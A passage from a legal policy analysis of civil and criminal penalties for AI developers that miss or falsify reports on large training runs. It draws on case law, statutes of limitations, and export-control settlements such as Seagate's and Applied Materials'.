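| FRONTIER Act, missing disclosure statement | $10,000 | $1.8 million, if section 4(j) does not also apply |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million | At least $180 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutting down AI systems | Up to $2 million | Up to $360 million |
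| Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | Up to $53,088 | Up to $9.6 million |

Settlements under the merger law can be far below the maximum. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, bought enough Wells Fargo shares in 2018 to require a filing but did not file until 2021. The maximum penalty for that delay of nearly three years was more than $50 million. He settled in 2024 for $985,320, about 2 percent of the maximum. At the same rate, a developer facing $180 million would pay less than $4 million. One settlement with an investor who eventually filed is weak evidence of what a company that hides a training run would pay, but developers' lawyers would cite it. The FTC also usually seeks no penalty for a first failure to file if it was inadvertent and the company promptly corrected it. That policy would suit honest miscounts near the computing threshold.

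### When a daily fine discourages confession

A daily penalty works well when the government will notice a missing report, because the company can stop the penalty from growing by filing. It works less well when a company hides a training run. Suppose Congress added a duty to report training runs, enforced with the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty. If a company gained $50 million by hiding a run for 180 days, the government would need at least a 28 percent chance of catching and punishing it to make the violation unprofitable. If the gain were $500 million, the penalty would be too small even if the government caught every violation.

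The daily count can also make a company less willing to file a late report. If it is 200 days late and nobody has noticed, filing exposes it to a penalty of up to $200 million. If it stays silent for another 100 days, the maximum rises to $300 million, but with a 25 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty is at most $75 million. The company does better by staying silent unless it can count on a large reduction for reporting itself.

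### One report or several violations?

A per-violation penalty is unclear unless the law defines what counts as one violation. The FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report to cover eleven subjects, from the model's release date to the results of its risk assessments. If a developer published nothing, the government might count one violation or eleven. Over 180 days, the penalty would be $180 million for one violation and almost $2 billion for eleven.

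The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Bittner v. United States* (2023), another case about the foreign bank account reports known as FBARs. Alexandru Bittner had failed, though not willfully, to file proper reports for five years. The government counted 272 account entries and sought $10,000 for each, or $2.72 million. Bittner argued that he owed $10,000 per report, or $50,000. The Court agreed, 5–4, because the law required him to file a report each year, and he broke that duty once a year however many accounts he left out. Congress had tied the penalty to individual accounts for some willful violations, but not for nonwillful ones.

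A developer with an incomplete transparency report would rely on *Bittner* and would probably win, because the FRONTIER Act requires "a report" and does not make each subject a separate duty. The result also seems sensible, because forgetting to list a model's languages and output formats is not twice as serious as forgetting only the languages.

For training runs, though, counting violations by report would favor developers that omit the most runs. Suppose a developer leaves three runs out of one quarterly notice and corrects it 180 days later. With a $1 million maximum, lawmakers could choose among four results.

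| Unit of violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Each report | $1 million |
| Each unreported run | $3 million |
| Each report, each day | $180 million |
| Each unreported run, each day | $540 million |

Under either per-report count, a developer that hides one run can hide two more without increasing its penalty. Counting by run would penalize each hidden run. Lawmakers would then need to define a run carefully, since engineers restart training after failures and often modify one model in several stages. Otherwise a government lawyer might count every restart as a new run, and a developer might call a year of separate projects a single run.

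### Does a missed deadline continue?

The leading case on whether a failure to file continues as an offense after the deadline is *Toussie v. United States* (1970), which concerned draft registration. Robert Toussie had to register within five days of his eighteenth birthday in June 1959. He never did, and prosecutors charged him in 1967. The Supreme Court held that his offense was complete when the five days ran out, so the five-year statute of limitations had expired in 1964. A regulation described the duty to register as continuing, but the Court found this insufficient. It would treat an offense as continuing only if Congress had said so explicitly or the nature of the crime showed that Congress must have intended it.

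*Toussie* was a criminal case, but companies use the same reasoning against civil penalties. In *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), the government sought penalties over power plants that a former owner had modified in the 1990s without the required construction permits. A federal appeals court in Chicago held that the violation occurred when construction began, rejecting the government's argument that it continued for as long as the plants operated. The claim was therefore years too late. If a law said only "report before training begins", a developer still selling a model it had trained without notice could similarly argue that its violation occurred when training began.

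The Supreme Court was more willing to find a continuing violation in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975). The company had agreed to an FTC order that barred it from "acquiring" other bakeries, and then acquired some. The lower courts treated each purchase as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The Supreme Court held that the violation continued each day the company kept the bakeries, so daily penalties applied. It reasoned that a company might otherwise accept a single small penalty as the cost of a profitable purchase.

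Unlike the draft law, the statute in *ITT* already provided for daily penalties when a company continued to disobey an order, and the Court had to decide only whether this conduct qualified. The FRONTIER Act also has a daily clause, which puts it closer to *ITT* than to *Toussie*. Even so, a developer that missed the 72-hour deadline for an incident report could argue that its violation was complete at the end of the third day and had nothing left to "continue". That argument would leave the daily clause with little effect on any duty that has a deadline, so a court would probably reject it. A clearer statute could avoid the dispute with a clause like this:

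> A developer commits a violation for each training run it fails to report by the due date. The duty to report continues after the due date and after training ends, until the developer files a complete report. Each day of delay is a separate violation.

The second sentence deals with both *Toussie* and *Midwest Generation*. The words "after training ends" matter because a reportable run might last only a month, and without them a developer could argue that the daily count stopped when training did. Lawmakers might apply the last sentence only to deliberate concealment and cap the total penalty at a share of revenue or computing cost. At $1 million a day for one run, the hypothetical developer's penalties would take more than five years to reach 3 percent of its annual revenue.

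### When does the government run out of time?

The FRONTIER Act has no time limit of its own, so the general federal one would apply. Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, the government must sue for a civil penalty within five years of the date "when the claim first accrued". In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court considered when a claim accrues if the defendant hid the violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued two investment managers in 2008 over an alleged fraud that ended in 2002. It argued that the five years should start when it discovered the fraud, as the time limit often does for a private victim.

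The Court unanimously refused. It reasoned that a private victim may have no reason to suspect fraud, while the SEC exists to look for it and can issue subpoenas and demand records. It also worried about leaving people exposed to punishment for an uncertain time. The first reason is weaker for a secret training run, since an agency that has never heard of a run doesn't know which records to demand. But the Court was interpreting the general statute, which would also cover AI reporting unless Congress wrote a different rule. *Gabelli* left open whether actively concealing a violation could extend the deadline, so a developer that lied to investigators might still face penalties after five years.

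Suppose a developer misses a reporting deadline in January 2028 and the government finds out in January 2034. If this counts as one violation, the claim expired in January 2033 and the developer owes nothing. If each day is a separate violation, the government can no longer sue over the first year but probably can over the last five, for a maximum of about $1.8 billion. The developer would object that the whole claim "first accrued" in 2028 and has expired, but this is hard to argue when the statute makes each day a separate violation.

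In April 2024, Congress extended the time limit for bringing claims under the main sanctions statutes from five years to ten. The same period would make sense for hidden training runs, because the evidence may come from an employee who speaks up only after leaving the company. A dispute about whether a report exists depends mostly on documents, so it would be less affected by fading memories or a change in the company's ownership. Congress would also have to make companies keep the documents that long. The Treasury extended its record-keeping requirement for sanctions to ten years in 2025, while the FRONTIER Act would let developers discard the redacted parts of a published report after five.

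State time limits are shorter. SB 53 sets none of its own, but section 340(b) of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue on "a statute for a forfeiture or penalty to the people". That limit probably applies, since only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty. Courts might count the year from when the state discovered or should have discovered the violation, but no court has decided this for SB 53. California lawmakers have set longer limits elsewhere, giving agencies five years from discovery to seek some hazardous-waste penalties.

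If OpenAI did have to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under SB 53, the 15-day deadline would have passed around early August. Under the one-year rule, the attorney general might have only until August 2027 to seek a penalty for the missing report. His existing claims under the Unfair Competition Law have a four-year limit. The California Supreme Court held in *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000) that this limit applies even when the claim is based on a violation of another statute with a shorter one. He could therefore still bring a late SB 53 claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

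The penalty section enacted by the New York Legislature also sets no deadline for bringing claims and does not count penalties by the day. New York's general rule for statutory penalties, CPLR 214(2), allows three years to sue, normally counted from the violation rather than its discovery. The attorney general has six years to bring claims under Executive Law section 63(12), the general statute on repeated or persistent illegality.

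| Claim | Likely time limit |
|---|---|
| Federal civil penalty, including under the FRONTIER Act | Five years from the violation |
| Federal sanctions violation | Ten years from the violation |
| SB 53 penalty | One year, with the starting date unsettled |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Four years |
| RAISE Act penalty | Three years from the violation |
| New York Executive Law section 63(12) | Six years |

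California's limit is the weakest of these. A large developer could fail to file a required risk summary for a year and then argue that the state had acted too late, even though the state might have needed that summary to notice the problem.

### Can an agency impose the fine itself?

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits of the kind that common-law courts once heard. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that this right covers suits for civil penalties. The jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, and the judge can then set the penalty. In a case about a missing report, a judge can rule for the government without a trial if nobody disputes that the duty applied and that the company didn't file.

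Many agencies used to avoid juries by imposing penalties in their own hearings. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) cast doubt on that practice. The SEC had used its own hearing to fine hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, mainly because civil penalties are meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could undermine more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

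An agency could argue that *Jarkesy* does not cover a missing training report, since the common law never required anyone to report a computation. In *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), the Court allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The argument is plausible for a report that never arrived but much weaker for a false one, which closely resembles fraud. A House bill on the environmental effects of data centers raises the same question. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency could fine an operator whose report was six months overdue, with the amount depending on the facility's size and the length of the delay.

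On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a safer method, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used in 2024 to penalize AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint over their handling of customers' location data. The penalties included about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. The companies paid and challenged the orders in different appeals courts, which disagreed about whether the orders violated the right to a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the orders were lawful because they did not bind anyone. A company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to sue and prove the case from the beginning, with no deference to the FCC's findings.

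Congress could give the Commerce Department the same power over AI reporting. Officials who understand training runs would investigate, hold an informal hearing and propose a penalty, and the developer could pay or wait for a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service suggests that, to stay close to the FCC model, the agency should not charge interest or an extra penalty on an unpaid order, or use the order against the developer in other matters. Congress could also let developers choose between an agency hearing and a court, since a developer that picks the hearing has arguably waived its right to a jury.

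Waiting would then save the company money. At a 10 percent annual return, a $57 million penalty paid three years later costs about $43 million in today's terms. A daily penalty could offset some of this saving. It should not conflict with the ruling, because it would grow due to the missing report and not the company's refusal to pay, but the Court did not consider that situation.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the U.S. Attorney General to sue for its ordinary penalties, rather than letting the Commerce Department impose them. That leaves enforcement to Justice Department lawyers, who may have other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead allow an agency to bring its own suits. As a different safeguard, the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue for the same penalties and injunctions if they opt in to receive the reports.

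That safeguard is limited because a federal suit can block a state's case. If the U.S. Attorney General has already sued a company over a violation, a state cannot sue it for the same violation. A later federal suit would pause an existing state case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own suit and settle for a small sum, which would probably end the state's claim too.

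The right to a jury trial is less of an obstacle for state regulators, because the Seventh Amendment's civil jury right does not bind the states. *Jarkesy* therefore does not prevent New York's regulator from holding a hearing and then fining a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, though the developer could still object under the state constitution.

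## What do export-control penalties and the Seagate settlement show?

BIS, which drafted the 2024 reporting rule, also fines companies for breaking export controls. In April 2023 it fined the American hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. BIS did not have to prove that Seagate meant to break the law, and it also imposed audits and a suspended ban on exports. An AI reporting law could use all of these measures, but it would need a different maximum fine, because the export maximum depends on the value of the illegal sale and failing to report a training run involves no sale.

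### Liability without intent

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Secretary of Commerce fine a company up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (50 U.S.C. 4819). Inflation adjustments raised the fixed sum to $374,474 in January 2025, and BIS's *Penalties* page still listed that figure in August 2026. An illegal sale worth $50,000 can therefore bring a fine of up to $374,474, and one worth $10 million can bring a fine of up to $20 million.

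The Act's criminal penalties, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for individuals, apply only to people who violate it "willfully", a word the civil clause does not contain. A federal appeals court had already allowed civil penalties without proof of knowledge under an earlier export law, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Some export offenses, such as deliberately evading the rules, do depend on what the company knew or intended, but a company can owe the ordinary civil penalty for an honest mistake. The Secretary can still consider the company's culpability and cooperation when setting the amount, so a company with a good excuse may owe less.

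Two other parts of the Act would suit AI reporting. Failing to meet a reporting or record-keeping requirement is a violation even if no harm follows. A company that has given the Commerce Department information about a license or order must also notify it in writing as soon as the company learns that an important fact or plan has changed. Under a similar AI rule, a developer that had told officials a run would stay below 10^26 operations would have to notify them if it decided to train for longer.

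These penalties would not have applied to BIS's 2024 proposal, because BIS based it on the Defense Production Act and placed it in its industrial-survey rules, not its export regulations. If Congress applied them to AI reporting, a company that missed four quarterly notices would face a penalty of up to about $1.5 million. That is nearly twice the usual criminal maximum for the same four notices under the Defense Production Act, and BIS could seek it without a prosecutor.

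BIS must offer the company a formal agency hearing before fining it, but the Act does not provide for a jury. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a company could argue that it is entitled to a jury, but Seagate and the other companies discussed below all settled, so no court ruled on that argument in their cases.

### How Seagate became Huawei's only supplier

In May 2019, BIS added Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that companies need a license to supply. In August 2020, it extended the license requirement to foreign-made products if the seller knew that Huawei was involved and the factory relied on major equipment that was the product of certain American technology.

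Three companies in the world could make hard drives, and two of them publicly stopped selling to Huawei. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, Seagate's chief financial officer told a conference in September 2020 that the company was still completing its assessment but that he didn't "see any particular restriction". Seagate soon became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. In December, Seagate and Huawei signed a three-year cooperation agreement that gave Seagate priority over Huawei's other suppliers.

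Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of its manufacturing. When BIS published the rule, it explained that equipment used at any stage could count. Seagate checked its disks for defects with a laser inspection system built using the American technology, and it made parts of its recording heads with other machines built using that technology. One equipment supplier notified Seagate in January 2021 that products made with its machines could need a license, but Seagate kept shipping for another eight months.

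Seagate's hard drive revenue from Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. In 2021 Seagate approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totaling more than $1 billion, including a $350 million line that it approved within minutes. By the time the sales ended on September 29, 2021, Seagate had sold or helped to move about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, in breach of the rule.

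BIS charged 429 violations, all under the basic ban on prohibited conduct, so it did not have to prove what Seagate's executives believed, even after the supplier's warning. Seagate admitted the conduct. If the law had punished only willful violations, the company could have argued for years that it had made an honest mistake.

### Was $300 million enough?

The settlement of April 19, 2023 let Seagate pay in 20 quarterly installments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. Seagate also had to complete three audits of its export compliance, the first by an outside consultant and the other two by its own staff. BIS imposed a five-year denial order, which would bar the company from transactions subject to US export controls, but suspended it as long as Seagate paid and delivered the audits on time.

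The $300 million fine equaled about 27 percent of the illegal sales and 14 percent of the $2.2 billion maximum. BIS (2023) said the fine was "more than twice" its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so that estimate was below $150 million. If the profit was close to $150 million, a $300 million fine would make such sales unprofitable on average only if the chance of punishment was above 50 percent. With the maximum fine, a chance of about 7 percent would be enough.

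Paying in installments lowered the fine's real cost to Seagate. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the payments were worth about $230 million on the day of the order, not counting any interest on the unpaid balance. Seagate's last payment is due almost seven years after its last illegal sale.

Seagate announced its position at a public conference while its competitors announced the opposite, so discovery was almost certain. It went ahead anyway, apparently because it thought the sales were legal. A larger fine does little to deter a company that doesn't think it is breaking the law, although the risk of being fined for an honest mistake gives it a reason to ask the regulator first. The case is therefore useful evidence about how to handle a developer that openly takes a wrong view of what it must report, but much less useful for one that hides a run.

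### Later settlements

BIS has since been much harsher on another company that misread the rules. Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon to make chips. After BIS restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, Applied Materials began sending partly built equipment to South Korea for assembly and testing before shipping it to SMIC. Its trade staff thought this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* explains that this test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations.

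BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding but still fined Applied Materials $252.5 million, which was twice the value of the equipment and, according to BIS (2026), the maximum the law allowed. The company also had to pay within 30 days, complete two internal audits and accept a suspended three-year denial order. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

At Applied Materials' rate, Seagate would have owed $2.2 billion. BIS did not explain the difference, but it had sent Applied Materials a letter naming SMIC, and the company then moved work abroad to keep supplying it. Seagate also lost money in its 2023 fiscal year, which may help explain the lower fine and the five years to pay. The settlements also came under different administrations.

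Even the maximum penalty was only about 1 percent of Applied Materials' $25.8 billion in revenue for 2022. BIS's investigators found that the company expected to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. The illegal shipments helped to protect that relationship, so the company could have gained more than its profit on the machines.

Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had less of an excuse. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred technology to organizations that develop supercomputers for China's military. One customer, a military university, used an alias. BIS (2025) fined the company $95 million, and Cadence also pleaded guilty in a criminal case. After the agencies credited some payments against each other, it owed more than $140 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to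 Plead Guilty*. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports that the BIS case involved 61 violations and that Cadence, too, had to complete two audits.

Penalties in smaller cases vary just as widely. According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), Exyte, a German engineering company, reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that sold machine parts to a Russian customer, paid almost four times the value of its sales. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* suggests this may be because the company knew two of the shipments were illegal when it made them. A fine can exceed twice the total value of the sales because the fixed sum applies separately to each small sale.

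| Company and settlement date | Value of illegal transactions | BIS fine | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45.3 million for most of the violations | $95 million | About 210% |
| Exyte, January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
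| Container Manufacturing, August 2026 | $265,000 | $1 million | About 380% |

Seagate paid a larger fine than any of the others, but the smallest as a share of its sales. Most BIS fines are far smaller than these. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency completed 53 administrative cases and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, which leaves an average of about $250,000 for the other 52 cases. Maximum fines are uncommon and most settlements are for less, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, so a developer's lawyers would expect to negotiate.

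### A proposal to raise the maximum

Rep. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in October 2025 to raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the transaction's value. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), from his office, argues that violators should face "real, not symbolic, consequences". The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 on April 22, 2026 to send the bill to the full House, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). House members also proposed the same increase as an amendment in 2026.

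Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research organization. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

The increase would have doubled the maximum penalty for Applied Materials to $505 million. It would probably have made little difference to Seagate, which paid a seventh of the existing maximum. For a missing report that involves no transaction, the maximum would rise to $1.2 million, close to the penalty California can already impose.

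### What could an AI reporting law copy?

Liability without intent would be the most useful feature of export controls to copy in an AI reporting law. BIS could then fine a developer that miscounted its operations or misread the definition of a run, without having to prove that it meant to break the law. Companies need clear guidance in return, and CSIS warns that the government has cut back on training and outreach for exporters even as fines rise. An AI law could require officials to answer within, say, 14 days when a developer asks whether a planned run is reportable. A developer that followed the answer would not be fined if the answer later proved wrong.

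Audits would also work well under training-run reporting laws, with some changes. Seagate and Applied Materials had to complete five audits in total, only one of which had to be external. An internal audit may be enough for a company that has misread a rule and wants to correct its procedures, but the government should require an outside auditor for a developer that has hidden a training run.

Suspended penalties give a company a reason to keep complying after it has settled. For example, a developer that hid a training run could agree to a $300 million fine, pay $100 million at once, and owe the other $200 million only if it broke the reporting law again within five years. Seagate's denial order, however, takes effect only if the company misses a payment or an audit, so another illegal sale would not trigger it. The suspended penalty in an AI settlement should also take effect after a late,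 missing or false report.

### Putting a price on a missing report

The transaction-based maximum works well for exports because a sale has a price, and the profit is usually much smaller than that price. A missing report has no price, but if a developer rented its chips, BIS could argue that the rental was the transaction behind the violation. A developer that owned its chips would have paid no rent. If two companies each hid a $1 billion run, the one that rented its chips might therefore face a maximum fine of $2 billion, and the one that owned them a maximum of $374,474.

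The obvious substitute is the cost of the run at market rates, as in SB 1047. The table applies the export-control percentages to a $1 billion run, with the same assumed gains from not reporting as before.

| Rate | Fine on a $1 billion run | Detection needed if the gain is $50 million | Detection needed if the gain is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as Seagate paid | $272 million | 18% | Cannot deter |
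| 53%, as Exyte paid | $526 million | 10% | 95% |
| 200%, the present export maximum | $2 billion | 2.5% | 25% |
| 400%, under the House proposal | $4 billion | 1.3% | 12.5% |

The export maximum could still be too low for a cheaper run. For a $140 million run, a penalty of twice the cost would be $280 million, which would not deter a developer that expected to gain $500 million, even if the government caught every violation.

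A fine of twice a training run's cost would also be harder to defend in court than the same multiple in an export case. Seagate's sales were themselves illegal, while hiding a lawful training run is much closer to failing to declare cash, as in *United States v. Bajakajian*. A maximum of 30 percent of the run's cost would be easier to justify and is close to the share of its illegal sales that Seagate paid as a penalty.

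## When is a false or missing report a crime, and who can be charged?

A developer that knowingly lies to the federal government about a training run commits a felony under a general statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, even if the reporting law sets only civil penalties. A developer that files nothing usually does not violate that statute. Prosecutors can charge the company, the employee who lied and any executive who took part. Executives who did not know about the lie are much harder to prosecute, which is the main argument for requiring a named executive to sign the report.

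### What prosecutors would have to prove

Suppose Congress requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department asks a developer how much computation its latest model took. The developer answers 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but the true figure is 2 × 10^26.

Section 1001 covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years. The general fines statute usually caps fines at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain if that is higher. *False Statements to the United States Government* (2026), a set of model jury instructions from the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court, lists what the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

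Jurisdiction would be easy to prove, because it means only that the agency has authority to act in the matter. The developer does not have to send the statement to the government. Giving the false figure to an outside auditor whose report went to the Commerce Department could be enough.

The statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence an official decision. An answer of 8 × 10^25 clearly could, since it would lead officials to believe that the developer had nothing to report. If the developer had said 2 × 10^26 when the true figure was 2.1 × 10^26, the error might not affect any decision. Prosecutors sometimes fail to prove materiality. ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Distinguishes “Bad Acts” From “Crimes” In Reversing False Statements Conviction* describes a case in which an appeals court threw out a conviction for that reason.

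Most cases would depend on whether the statement was false and what the person making it knew. Under the Sixth Circuit instructions, the defendant must have known that the statement was false and that the conduct was unlawful, but need not have known which law the conduct broke.

### Four explanations for the wrong number

The developer might have made an **honest estimate**. Suppose it used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, the total was 2 × 10^26. An engineer who wrongly assumed 16 percent would get 8 × 10^25, which is a bad mistake but not a crime. The defense would be much weaker if the engineer had a dashboard showing 40 percent. An executive who suspected the figure was wrong and told staff not to check it could also be convicted, because courts let juries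 treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

**A disputed counting method** is harder to prosecute. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took another 1.2 × 10^26, but the developer counted only the first stage. The leading case is the Third Circuit's *United States v. Harra* (2021), which concerned four executives of the bank Wilmington Trust. Regulators required the bank to report "past due" loans but did not define the term. The bank left out loans whose repayment date had passed if the borrowers were still paying interest and the loans were being renewed. At one point it reported $8.5 million in past-due loans, when the total including the omitted loans was $296.6 million.

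A jury convicted all four executives, but the Third Circuit reversed the false-statement convictions. It held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, the government must prove the statement false under every objectively reasonable reading of the requirement. A question-and-answer page on another bank regulator's website gave some support to the executives' reading. An AI agency should therefore be careful with informal guidance, since every developer could cite a single loosely worded answer as a defense.

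The developer could have used this defense under BIS's 2024 proposal, which did not specify how to add up successive runs. The defense would probably fail under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill counts later reinforcement learning toward the total. But the bill does not specify whether failed attempts count, so the developer would have a much better argument if the missing 1.2 × 10^26 operations came from crashed runs that it had discarded.

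This defense fails when the technical rule is clear, as a recent case shows. The founder of Keystone Biofuels and his successor told the Environmental Protection Agency that their fuel met an industry standard when it did not. They argued that the standard let buyers and sellers agree on a later time for the fuel to comply. In *United States v. Race Miner* (2026), Judge Chung found no ambiguity and upheld both men's convictions. Another judge on the panel, Jennifer Mascott, suggested that the *Harra* rule may conflict with *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that every statute has a single best meaning. If courts abandon *Harra*, a developer with a reasonable but mistaken reading could still argue that it did not know its statement was false.

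The developer might also have **split the run deliberately** into stages of 8 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, and disclosed only the first. Section 1001 also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" if the defendant had a duty to disclose it. If the law adds the stages together, an instruction to staff to keep each one under the threshold would be strong evidence of a scheme. If the law counts each stage as a separate run, the developer may have lawfully avoided reporting. A similar problem arose with people who split cash transactions to avoid bank reports. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

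**Silence** is the hardest case to prosecute under section 1001. A developer that files nothing has broken its duty to disclose, but prosecutors must also prove that it used a trick or scheme. Renting chips through a shell company would probably qualify, while ignoring a deadline probably would not. Deleting training logs to obstruct a federal inquiry is a separate crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Under the Defense Production Act, deliberate silence was at most a misdemeanor. BIS proposed follow-up confirmations for companies that had already filed a notice. To hide a run, such a company would have had to miss a deadline that officials were watching or tell a lie that prosecutors could charge as a felony.

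### Which AI laws make lying a crime?

The frontier AI laws and the main federal bill punish false statements only with civil penalties. Section 1001 would still apply to a developer's false statements to federal officials, because the FRONTIER Act does not displace it.

| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Material false statements in federal matters | Knowing and willful | Five years in prison, plus a fine |
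| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Inaccurate statements or false impressions in a transparency report | Knowing | Civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day |
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its safety framework | No knowledge required | Civil penalty of $1 million, for large developers only |

The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this adds little because the rule already applies only to knowing falsehoods. The same exemption matters much more in SB 53. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable, so a large developer could owe a penalty for a sincere but careless claim about its safety testing.

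The FRONTIER Act's ban does not cover incident reports or the regular summaries of risk from internal use. The only crime the bill creates is willfully violating an emergency order. Prosecutors would have to rely on section 1001 to charge someone for a lie in an incident report.

SB 53's ban would not usually cover the false figure of 8 × 10^25, because a computing total is not a statement about catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act also bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Section 1001 does not cover false statements to state agencies, but state criminal law may. New York, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly file a false document with a public office.

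### How a company becomes guilty

Because a company acts through its employees, it can be convicted of their crimes, as the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A company is generally guilty if an employee commits the crime while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if company policy forbids it. An engineer who understates a training run in a report to help the developer avoid scrutiny can therefore make the developer guilty of a felony.

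The law is less clear when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. One engineer may know that the run took 2 × 10^26 operations, while a lawyer who knows the threshold has seen only an old estimate. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, ruling that the jury could combine what different employees knew. But the jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully, and other courts have been reluctant to infer an intent to deceive by combining what several innocent employees knew. If the lawyer honestly submitted the old estimate, the developer would probably not be guilty of lying.

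### When can prosecutors charge an executive?

Personal liability could deter an executive whose launch bonus is worth more than her share of a corporate fine. Under section 1001, though, prosecutors would have to prove that she made the false statement, ordered it or knowingly helped, so an executive who never asked about the computing total might avoid conviction.

The responsible-officer doctrine removes the need to prove knowledge, but only for certain offenses. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping mislabeled and adulterated drugs, although he had no personal part in the shipments. The Court applied the same principle in *United States v. Park* (1975) to the head of a national supermarket chain, who was fined $250 because the chain had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove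 that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

The penalties can include prison. Two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, each received a three-month sentence after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine would not help with a section 1001 charge, which requires a knowing and willful lie. To use it, Congress would have to create a new misdemeanor that made the executive in charge of computing guilty if a required report never arrived. A criminal conviction seems too harsh for a late report. Courts accepted the doctrine for food and drugs partly because consumers cannot protect themselves, and a missing report is further removed from any injury. A personal civil penalty would give the executive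 much the same reason to check that reports are filed, without giving a criminal record to someone who did not know about the violation.

### What a signature would add

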